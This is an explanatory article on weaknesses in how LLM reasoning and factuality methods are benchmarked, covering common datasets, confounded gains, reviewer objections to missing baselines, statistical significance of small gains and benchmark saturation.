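# Weak benchmarks and missing baselines in evaluations of LLM reasoning and factuality methods

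## What an evaluation of a reasoning or factuality method compares

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLMs make mistakes on problems that take several steps, and they state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed many methods for reducing these errors in an existing model. These methods reword the request, combine several answers, alter the model's internal computation as it writes, train it further, or check its output afterwards. Reasoning methods aim to help the model solve problems where it has to work out the answer, as in mathematics, while factuality methods aim to make its statements about the world true more often.

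The evidence for a new method nearly always comes from one kind of experiment. The authors choose a model and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. They run the model on the questions with their method, and again with a simpler or older procedure, the baseline. They score each run as a percentage and report the difference as the gain. So "our method improves reasoning by 8 points" literally means only that this model, on these questions and under this scoring rule, scored 8 percentage points higher with the method than with the baseline the authors picked. The broader claim that the method improves reasoning depends on assumptions about the questions and the baseline, and reviewers attack those assumptions.

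### Methods for reasoning

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is part of most later methods. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight example problems with worked solutions before the real question. The model then writes its own intermediate steps before answering. Their baseline, standard prompting, used example problems with only the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models, while models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing.

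Self-consistency replaces the single chain with many. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model sample 40 chains, choosing each token partly at random so that the chains differ. A script then discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

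where $a_i$ is the final answer of chain $i$ and $m$ is the number of chains. The vote works because errors scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right only 30% of the time: if its wrong answers spread over many values, the right one still wins. (The same arithmetic hurts on a question where one particular mistake is more common than the right answer. There, more samples only make the wrong result more certain.) With PaLM-540B, a Google model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% for one greedy pass, meaning one answer with the likeliest token taken every time, to 74.4%.

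In self-correction, a model reads its own answer, criticises it and writes a revised one. Multi-agent debate extends this to several copies of a model. Each copy answers independently, then receives the other copies' answers in its prompt and writes an updated answer. After a round or two, the copies usually agree. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate mainly with three copies and two rounds, and included self-correction among its baselines. Self-correction raised accuracy on simple arithmetic from 67.0% to 72.1% but lowered it on GSM8K from 77.0% to 75.0%.

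Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the model's parameters. During training, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program compares each final answer with the reference, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The check is easy to run but covers only the final answer, so a bad derivation that happens to reach the right answer gets full reward. To address this, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a separate model to grade solutions, called a reward model, on human labels for every step. It picked correct solutions out of a large sample better than a reward model trained on final answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed, and proposes step checks that a program can carry out.

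### Methods for factuality

Some factuality methods change decoding, the rule that chooses each next token from the probabilities the model assigns. One variant favours tokens whose probability rises between the model's middle and last layers, on the hypothesis that factual knowledge enters late in the computation. Other methods use steering, which changes the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Researchers record activations for true and false statements, compute the direction that separates the two groups, and add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes.

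In retrieval, a program searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, without changing the model itself. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that retrieval reduces factual errors and gives the model access to information that changes over time.

A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be false but doesn't improve the answer, so its evaluation measures how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Detector research also uses maths benchmarks. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one on the grounds that flawed steps and wrong final answers often occur together in it.

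### The four datasets

Four datasets recur throughout this literature.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K by paying people to write 8,500 grade-school math word problems, about 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person eats (six). The model answers in free text, and a script compares the final number with the reference answer.

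MATH is a harder benchmark. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one easy problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven. The final answer goes in a marked box, and a script compares it with the reference after standardizing the notation, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer.

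The MATH-500 subset exists because Lightman and colleagues needed more training problems. They moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training data and evaluated on the remaining 500, which they had picked uniformly at random. Other researchers then adopted the 500 because running them takes less compute than running the full test.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students gather 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources such as practice exams. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with the options 75, 76 (correct), 22 and 23. In the original set-up, the script picks whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability,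 so the model doesn't write an answer. Random guessing scores about 25%.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the smallest and least typical of these benchmarks. It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (GPT-3's answer was that arthritis may follow. GPT-3 was OpenAI's model at the time.) In the main format, the model writes a sentence, and a human or a specially trained judge model marks it true or false. A multiple-choice format compares the probabilities that the model gives to true and false reference answers. "No comment" counts as truthful, so answers are also rated on whether they are informative.

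The datasets became standard for practical reasons. They are free to download, and a script can score most of the formats in minutes without an expert. They also left a lot of room for improvement when they appeared. GPT-3 reached 43.9% on MMLU, and the best early result on MATH was 6.9%. Later papers kept using the datasets because they could then compare their scores with earlier ones. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes GSM8K as the "gold-standard benchmark" for grade-school maths. Scores from different papers are less comparable than they look, though. As van Duijn and colleagues note, experimenters run the same benchmark in different ways, and two published scores may differ for that reason alone.

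### What a measured gain consists of

A reported gain is a sum of several things, only one of which the authors want to claim:

reported gain = real effect of the method + extra compute + handicap of the baseline + artefacts of the dataset + noise

Extra compute is the part of a method's measured gain that the baseline would also have made with the same budget of tokens or model calls. The baseline's handicap is the part that comes from giving it a worse prompt, worse settings or less information. Artefacts are points that come from quirks of the questions or the scoring rather than from the ability under test. Noise is the effect of chance in which questions and random samples were used. It is as likely to lower the gain as to raise it, but authors who try several variants tend to report the one that scored best, so noise inflates published gains on average.

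More baseline runs can separate some of these terms. Let $M$ be the method's score and $B_0$ the reported baseline. Let $B_1$ be the baseline's score once it gets the method's budget, and $B_2$ its score once it also gets an equally good prompt and the same information. Then

$$M - B_0 = (B_1 - B_0) + (B_2 - B_1) + (M - B_2).$$

The first bracket is the effect of extra compute, and the second is the effect of the handicap. The third mixes the real effect with artefacts and noise. Separating these requires different questions or more questions, and further baselines can't do it. The split between compute and handicap also depends on the order of the steps, because a better prompt may leave fewer errors for a vote to correct.

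Du and colleagues' debate experiment allows part of this calculation. On GSM8K, a single copy of the model scored 77.0% and debate scored 85.0%, a gain of 8 points. A plain majority vote over several copies that never saw one another's answers scored 81.0%, so half of the gain came without debate. The other 4 points can't be attributed to debate alone, because the debating copies wrote an extra round of answers and each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. On MMLU, the reported gain is 7.2 points, from 63.9% to 71.1%, but the published results include no majority vote for that benchmark, so readers can't make even this partial split.

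Comparisons between methods with unequal compute budgets date back to GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues compared one answer from a fine-tuned model with the best of 100 answers as ranked by a trained verifier. This fairly tests whether sampling plus a verifier beats a single attempt, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the verifier. Self-consistency's 17.9-point gain likewise comes from comparing 40 chains with one. If the claim is just that sampling and voting help, the extra compute is part of the method and its effect belongs in the gain. The extra compute becomes a confounder when someone claims that a more elaborate scheme makes the model reason better. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 120 papers in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and concluded that many improvements come from better elicitation, sampling or verification and leave the underlying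 reasoning unsolved.

Wei and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting helps only because the model uses more computation on the extra tokens. They had the model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. The dots gave it extra tokens but no reasoning, and accuracy stayed about level with standard prompting. Having the model write its reasoning after the answer did not help either. The dots are an imperfect control because an equation is usually shorter than a full chain of thought, but the result is evidence that extra tokens alone do not explain the gain.

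Suppose a paper proposes a method in which a model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it several times, and tests the method on 500 multiple-choice science questions.

| Change to the experiment | Baseline (%) | Method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the result as published | 76 | 84 | 8 |
| Baseline may spend as many tokens as the method, on a vote | 79 | 84 | 5 |
| Baseline also gets the method's worked examples and answer format | 81 | 84 | 3 |
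| Drop 150 questions that a model can answer from the options alone | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| Repeat ten times on 5,000 new questions of the same kind | 78.5 | 79.5 | 1 |

Extra compute accounts for 3 of the 8 points and the poorer prompt for 2. Another point comes from the 150 guessable questions, of which the method got 140 right and the baseline 132, perhaps because each rewrite involves another look at the options. One more point was luck. The remaining point may well be real, but a gain that small would hardly have been enough to justify the paper.

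The terms can also be negative, which makes the published gain too small. This happens if the authors tuned the baseline's prompt for a week and the method's for an afternoon. It also happens when a benchmark is near its ceiling. If the baseline already scores 99%, a method that removes half of all errors gains only half a point.

### The two objections

Reviewers' complaints about weak benchmarks and missing baselines come down to two objections.

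*The test cannot support the claim.* The questions and scoring rule could produce the same result whether or not the claim is true. The questions may be too easy, the model may have seen them in training, or they may measure some other ability. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 99.4%, which leaves only three wrong answers out of 500 for a new method to correct. Even a perfect baseline would not answer this objection, which also covers artefacts and noise.

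*The comparison does not isolate the method.* The two runs differ in something besides the method, so even a real, repeatable difference in results may have another cause. Examples include giving the method extra compute or handicapping the baseline. Better questions won't fix this problem, which requires a better baseline.

A paper can have a weak benchmark or a poor baseline without having both, and each problem needs its own fix. Lightman and colleagues addressed both. Their step-trained and answer-trained reward models had learned from different data, so they ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of supervision, and step-level supervision still performed better. Because the model might have seen MATH problems in training, they also tested on more than 200 questions from exams newer than its training data. On those questions, the step-trained reward model scored 72.9%, compared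 with 63.8% for the answer-trained one and 61.3% for a majority vote given the same 100 samples per question.

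## What reviewers object to and when they are right

Complaints about baselines and datasets are among the most common in machine-learning reviews. The best evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 19,000 papers and 74,000 reviews from 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, copied out each passage in the reviews that stated a weakness and assigned it a category and subcategory from a fixed list. The category for experiments includes weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations (runs with one part of the method removed) and unfair comparisons (tuning the proposed method but not the others).

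Within that category, reviewers most often objected to weak or insufficient baselines, too few datasets or too narrow a domain, missing ablations, and poor reproducibility. Unfair comparison was not among the most common concerns. Reviewers seem more likely to ask for a missing baseline than to check whether an included one was tested fairly, perhaps because a gap in a results table is easier to notice than a badly chosen prompt in an appendix.

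Reviewers mention weak baselines and limited datasets mostly in reviews that give low ratings, and complaints of all kinds become rarer as the rating rises. Kargaran and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts a review's rating from its length and the categories it mentions. Complaints about experiments had the second-largest weight (0.32), after complaints about novelty (0.47). This doesn't show that weak baselines cause low ratings, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper writes more criticism of every sort. The weaknesses section averaged 206 words for rejected papers and 168 for papers chosen for talks. The category labels are also rough. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 84% of the time on a small validation set, but the researchers had used the same set to pick the best prompt. They also instructed GPT-4o to use a listed category even if the connection was as weak as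 1%.

Authors have good reason to run whatever experiment a reviewer asks for. After authors replied in 2025, reviewers raised the score in 23% of reviews and left it unchanged in 75%. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average rating rose and 8% of those whose rating stayed the same. Replies that included evidence, such as a new experiment or baseline, were associated with higher scores, while vague defences were not. These are correlations, but an author who saw them would probably run the experiment before asking whether it was necessary.

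### How many complaints are unfounded

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use the term "lazy thinking" for criticism that rests on a quick rule of thumb. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) studied it in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, using 684 reviews from 2022. The reviews came from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main NLP conferences. GPT-4 selected candidate passages from the weaknesses sections, and experts sorted 500 of them into 16 kinds of lazy thinking plus two classes for passages that were sound or too vague to judge. The most common kind was a request for extra experiments without proper justification.

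The researchers ranked lazy complaints against one another but did not count justified requests for experiments, so the result doesn't show what share of all such requests are lazy. A broader figure comes from the organisers' report on the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which Purkayastha and colleagues cite. Lazy heuristics made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews, though authors are not neutral judges of this.

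Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of submissions, are better placed to judge whether a criticism is right. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set called ReviewCritique, in which area chairs marked passages from the reviews of 100 papers as valid or invalid. They judged 1,374 passages valid and 364, about a fifth, wrong or unsupported. The passages cover every kind of weakness, so the rate for baseline requests could be higher or lower.

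Even experts often disagree about which objections are sound. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, took 60 reviews of papers rejected from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and marked 168 passages that disputed a claim. For 48 of these, the annotators could not find the exact claim in the paper. In a pilot on five reviews, annotators also rated how well-founded each objection was, and their agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Purkayastha and colleagues' two annotators started at 0.31 on a comparable scale and reached 0.52 only after the team rewrote the guidelines and added worked examples. A second opinion on whether a request is fair is therefore of fairly little use unless both people apply the same explicit test.

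### Reviews written by language models

LLMs now write some reviews, and their objections tend to differ from those of human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared the two on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with matched topics: 100 accepted for talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper from the same instructions, without web access. The researchers then grouped all the weaknesses stated in the human and LLM reviews into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. The LLMs criticised insufficient comparison with baselines more often than the human reviewers did, and raised computational efficiency and resource costs less often.

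The study did not check whether any of these complaints were correct, and it covers one conference year and one prompt. It still gives reason to expect more baseline requests as LLM reviews spread. A model can write such a request in seconds, but answering it can take authors weeks. "The comparison with baselines is insufficient" is also a safe criticism of nearly any paper, since no paper includes every baseline. The lower interest in resource use may matter more for reasoning methods, many of which gain accuracy by using extra tokens. A reviewer who never asks how many tokens a method uses is less likely to notice that the baseline was allowed only a fraction as many.

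The evidence on whether LLM objections are sound is older and weaker. Ou and colleagues found that four models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o1, did poorly at finding flaws in a paper's claims without a human review to start from. Zou and colleagues built a system in which one LLM raises weaknesses and another defends the paper, and the exchange eliminated roughly 40–60% of the weaknesses. But the judge was also an LLM, and current models are considerably stronger.

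Conferences have responded with rules about who may use LLMs for reviewing and how. ICLR let its 2026 reviewers use LLMs but required them to disclose it, and those who didn't risked having their own submissions rejected unread. ACL Rolling Review can bar reviewers who submit LLM-generated reviews from submitting papers in the next cycle. According to its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), its software now checks reviews for ten common faults, including unjustified requests for extra experiments and for comparisons with closed models (models whose developers release neither the parameters nor the training data).

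### Two papers under review

*Adaption-of-Thought* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024), submitted to ACL Rolling Review, presents AdoT, a prompting method that estimates how hard a question is and puts worked examples of similar difficulty in the prompt. The paper reports gains of up to 5.5 points on arithmetic tasks and 7.4 on symbolic tasks. In the public reviews, one reviewer's only listed weakness was that the evaluation used a single model, GPT-3.5. The authors pointed to results on three sizes of Llama 2 in their appendix, and also ran GPT-4. Because GPT-4 cost 60 times as much per token, they limited that run to the five strongest rival methods and one dataset for each type of task. AdoT still outperformed those methods by 2.9 points on average.

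Under "suggestions", the same reviewer mentioned a simpler baseline that picks worked examples by their similarity to the question. This comparison tests the paper's central claim more directly. If similar examples help just as much, the benefit comes from having relevant examples and the difficulty estimate adds nothing. The authors replied that they had already run this baseline and that AdoT beat it. Another reviewer asked whether the difficulty score measured difficulty at all. The authors responded by sorting questions into ten groups by score and showing that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% in the easiest group to 62% in the hardest.

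The reviewer who had asked about other models kept a favourable score of 4, and the area chair recommended the paper for Findings, a companion publication to the main conference. The area chair suggested only one revision, adding more recent and powerful models such as GPT-4, although the authors had already posted GPT-4 results in the discussion. A fourth reviewer had promised to raise a score of 2.5 if the authors explained one step of the method. The authors explained it and sent three reminders, but got no reply.

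PeerJ's *Review History* for a comparison of chain-of-thought prompts shows an editor handling the same kind of complaint. The study tested many prompts on several models and limited every answer to 512 tokens. One reviewer wondered whether that limit, rather than the prompts, caused some of the errors, since a prompt that makes the model revise its work needs longer answers. The reviewer also wanted more varied datasets and a discussion of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had seen the test questions in training. The other reviewer asked whether a paraphrase of each prompt would have done better.

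The editor asked for major revisions but let the authors either run more settings or convincingly justify why the existing ones were sufficient for their research questions. After the revision, the first reviewer was positive and listed a larger token limit only as a possible extra experiment. The editor accepted the paper in March 2024, noting that the authors had fixed their quotation marks and added the cost of the experiments. This decision was lenient about the token limit, which could change the ranking of the prompts and so affects the main finding. The paraphrases matter for the same reason.

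### When a request is unfair

Reviewer guidelines limit requests for extra experiments. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a paper needs only enough evidence to support its claim. Requests for anything further belong under suggestions, and a reviewer who thinks a comparison is essential has to justify it. ICLR permits requests for new experiments if they are limited in scope and help validate results already in the paper. Both venues say that failing to beat the best published score is not in itself a reason to reject. NeurIPS, in its 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, warns that vague statements are "unfairly difficult for authors to address". *Meta-Reviewing for ACL-ARR (EMNLP)*, written by a meta-reviewer, complains that reviewers still tend to conflate weaknesses with requests and suggestions, when their job is to judge the paper as it is.

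A request for a missing baseline is most clearly unreasonable when another group published that baseline at about the same time, because the authors could not have been expected to include it. ICLR does not require a comparison with work published in the two months before the deadline, or with work available only as a preprint. ACL Rolling Review uses a three-month window and, for a resubmitted paper, counts back from the original deadline, so that authors don't have to add new comparisons each time they revise. A paper can follow these rules and still be wrong to claim the best known result, because many prompting methods circulate as preprints for months and one of them may already have done better.

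A request can also be unfair because the baseline uses information the method does not have. Suppose a paper proposes a prompt that makes a model's unaided answers more truthful, and a reviewer wants it compared with a system that looks answers up in an encyclopedia. The lookup system would probably do better, but that would not show whether the prompt works. The comparison becomes relevant if the paper recommends the prompt to people who could just as easily use the lookup system.

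Objections are harder to judge when the missing experiment is expensive. A team with a few hundred dollars can't rerun everything on the most expensive model, and rejecting its paper for that reason would leave such research to rich laboratories. But the claim may still need that experiment. The sensible remedies are to run a smaller version, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4, or to narrow the claim. The reviewer who had asked for other models also accepted a narrower claim, remarking that a method mainly for models of Llama 2's class would be fine as long as readers knew. Closed models raise a further problem. As ACL Rolling Review points out, nobody outside the developer knows what is in their training data, so the comparison may not mean much even if the team can pay for it.

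Whether a request for another dataset is fair depends on how much the paper claims. A paper about school arithmetic does not need results on law questions, but a title that announces better "reasoning" justifies the request. ACL Rolling Review's list of common faults in papers includes treating a few question-answering benchmarks as "reasoning". An author who finds such a request unfair can therefore often resolve it by narrowing the title. The same list includes baselines not tuned well enough for a fair comparison.

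### A test for a fair objection

An objection to a missing comparison is fair if it names a specific alternative explanation for the result that the comparison would rule out. The reviewer should be able to say how the comparison would turn out if that explanation were true. If it would turn out the same under either explanation, it may be interesting, but the paper doesn't depend on it.

| Request | Rival explanation | Result that would support the rival |
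|---|---|---|
| "Compare with more recent methods" | None given | None |
| Pick worked examples by similarity | Any relevant examples help, whatever their difficulty | The simpler selection scores as well |
| Raise the 512-token limit | Some prompts lost because the model ran out of room | The ranking of the prompts changes |
| Repeat the test on a stronger model | The method only repairs errors that weak models make | The gain disappears |
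| Use questions written after the model's training | The model remembers the answers | The gain disappears on the new questions |

The first request fails as written, but the reviewer may be able to fix it by naming a method and a reason. ICLR reprints a critical review of a reinforcement-learning paper as a model for its reviewers, and that review does this. The paper used the same step size, which controls how fast an algorithm learns, for every algorithm. The reviewer objected that the new algorithm might simply work better at that value. The authors can tell from this objection which experiment to run (tune the step size separately for each algorithm) and what result would answer it.

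Reviewers can always invent another rival explanation, so there also has to be some reason to take the explanation seriously, such as an earlier result or a visible feature of the experiment. In Du and colleagues' debate results on GSM8K, a plain vote accounted for half of the gain, which is a strong reason to ask for the missing vote on MMLU. That experiment would be easy to run and would have a real chance of changing the conclusion.

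## How small a gain a benchmark can show

Simple arithmetic can show whether a reviewer is right to object that a benchmark is too easy. A method's gain cannot exceed the headroom, the gap between the baseline's score and the highest score the benchmark allows. To be convincing, the gain must also be larger than the differences that chance produces between two runs. If the headroom is smaller than those differences, even a perfect method could not have shown a convincing gain, and the objection is fair.

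### How much room is left

When MMLU appeared, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, which left 56 points of room for improvement. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the most capable models had passed 90% on both MMLU and MATH and scored about 95% on GSM8K. Some developers had already stopped reporting GSM8K scores for new models, so later scores are scarce.

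Newer benchmarks fill up quickly too. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks up to August 2025. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the 25 that no model had beaten, 60% dated from 2025 and another 32% from 2024. The companies also tended to drop a benchmark once their models did well on it. (A score of 80% still leaves plenty of room to test a method, so these figures say more about the speed of the process than about how many benchmarks are used up.)

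FrontierMath shows how fast a benchmark can run out of room for improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had mathematicians write its problems from scratch, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The hardest problems form a separate set, Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and its successor Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. A later model scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from many disciplines, has more room left. The best score on it was 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives 74.2% for that model with tools.

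Replacement benchmarks are expensive. For *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the organisers set aside $260,000 and paid mathematicians up to $3,623 for each new problem. Every large open model in a screening panel had failed to solve the 340 problems in the harder part. Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, did best with 30.4%, though that figure is probably out of date, given what happened to FrontierMath within a year. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Such a set has the most headroom possible, but it's of little use for testing a prompt if the model solves none of the problems with or without it.

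This floor effect also appears with ordinary problems and small models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after extra training. Its score on a 30-question competition went from 0.0% to 0.3%, which is almost no evidence of whether the training helped. On MATH-500 it went from 3.3% to 12.0%. A related model specialised in maths started at 51.7% on MATH-500, so it would be a bad objection to a paper about that model to say that the benchmark is saturated. Headroom depends on the model as well as the benchmark, and a reviewer should check the baseline's score in the paper before citing the highest score any model has reached.

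### The standard error of a score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions of the same kind that someone could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a true accuracy of $p$ and $n$ questions, the typical size of this chance variation is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1319} = 0.006$, or 0.6 percentage points. If two groups measure a baseline and a method separately, both scores vary by chance, so the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.85 points. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The difference must therefore exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 points,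 which is 22 questions, a third of the 66 that the baseline gets wrong.

The same calculation for other benchmarks gives very different results:

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Headroom (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95% (early 2025) | 5 | 1.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.4% (GPT-5) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 90% (early 2025) | 10 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 25.8 | 2.4 |
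| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 285 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 13 | 5.5 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 41 | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | 12 | 14 |

The FrontierMath rows count only the private problems, which Epoch AI uses for its scores. The formula overstates the difference needed near 100%, but it's accurate enough to show that a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have finer resolution. Tier 4 is far harder than GSM8K, but it's much worse at detecting a small improvement because it has so few problems. MMLU has the finest resolution in the table, although wrong reference answers reduce its headroom.

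A small gap between two benchmark scores can easily come from chance. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own measurements. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures were 86.4% and 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 54% of the time. Papers on new methods often report gains of about this size on benchmarks of similar length.

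### Comparing answers to the same questions

The 1.7-point rule for GSM8K assumes separate measurements, but a method paper normally runs the baseline and the method on the same questions. This allows a more sensitive test. Questions that both runs get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the changed ones matter: let $b$ be the number that the method fixes and $c$ the number that it breaks. If the method has no effect, each changed question is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

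$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 counts as significant. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. With few changed questions, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

Take a net gain of 13 questions on GSM8K, which is 1 percentage point:

| Fixed | Broken | Net gain | $z$ | Exact probability under chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10 | 13 | 2.26 | 0.035 |
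| 33 | 20 | 13 | 1.79 | 0.10 |

Only the first result is significant, although a paper would report both as a rise from 95% to 96%. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless the paper also includes the counts or the individual answers, which are easy to add.

The test can detect a 1-point gain because two runs of the same model tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors of two 95% runs were unrelated, one run would be right and the other wrong on about 125 questions. In the first row this happens on only 33, so the difference in scores varies less by chance. Small gains are harder to detect if a method fixes many wrong answers but also spoils many right ones, as a self-correction prompt might when it makes the model doubt both.

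The coin-toss test also requires a method to fix at least six questions. A split as lopsided as six fixed and none broken has a 3.1% probability by chance, below the usual 5% threshold, but five and none has 6.3%. In a single run, no method can therefore show a significant improvement over a baseline that makes five errors or fewer. This applies to GPT-5 on MATH-500, where it makes three errors, and to Claude Fable 5 on the private Tier 4 problems, where its 88% corresponds to five.

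### A saturation index

Arithmetic of this kind can also show whether a benchmark still separates the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, collected the scores of the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks. With $s_1$ for the best score and $s_5$ for the fifth, they calculated

$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

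$R$ is the spread of the top five models' scores, measured in standard errors. The index $S$ is close to 1 if the differences between these scores are within the noise and close to 0 if the scores are clearly apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

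That count depends heavily on the decision to divide by the square root of the number of questions $n$, where the usual formula divides by $n$ itself. Akhtar and colleagues did this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. But this treats the 1,319 questions of GSM8K as if there were 36. If the best model scored 97% on GSM8K and the fifth-best 95%, the index would be 0.83, which is high saturation. With the full $n$, it would be 0.001, in the lowest of the five bins.

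The paper's own sensitivity check found the same thing. With the full $n$, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Since a larger $n$ always shrinks the standard error, every index must have fallen or stayed the same, so the number of highly saturated benchmarks can't have been above 29 and was presumably well below it. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same bin. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" is mostly a product of the formula. A compromise between using the full $n$ and ignoring it has some merit, because some noise, such as the effect of the prompt's wording, doesn't shrink as questions are added, but the data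 give no reason to choose the square root in particular.

The formula also omits half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated if the top models are indistinguishable and near the ceiling, but their formula takes the best score as the ceiling. Five models that all score 20% would therefore get a high index, even though the benchmark has 80 points of headroom and could be an excellent choice for testing a method.

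Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that protect a benchmark from saturation. Larger test sets were less saturated, but partly because the saturation index itself depends on $n$. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Private test sets didn't help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Keeping questions private is also meant to prevent contamination, and it can do that even if models saturate the benchmark by getting better.

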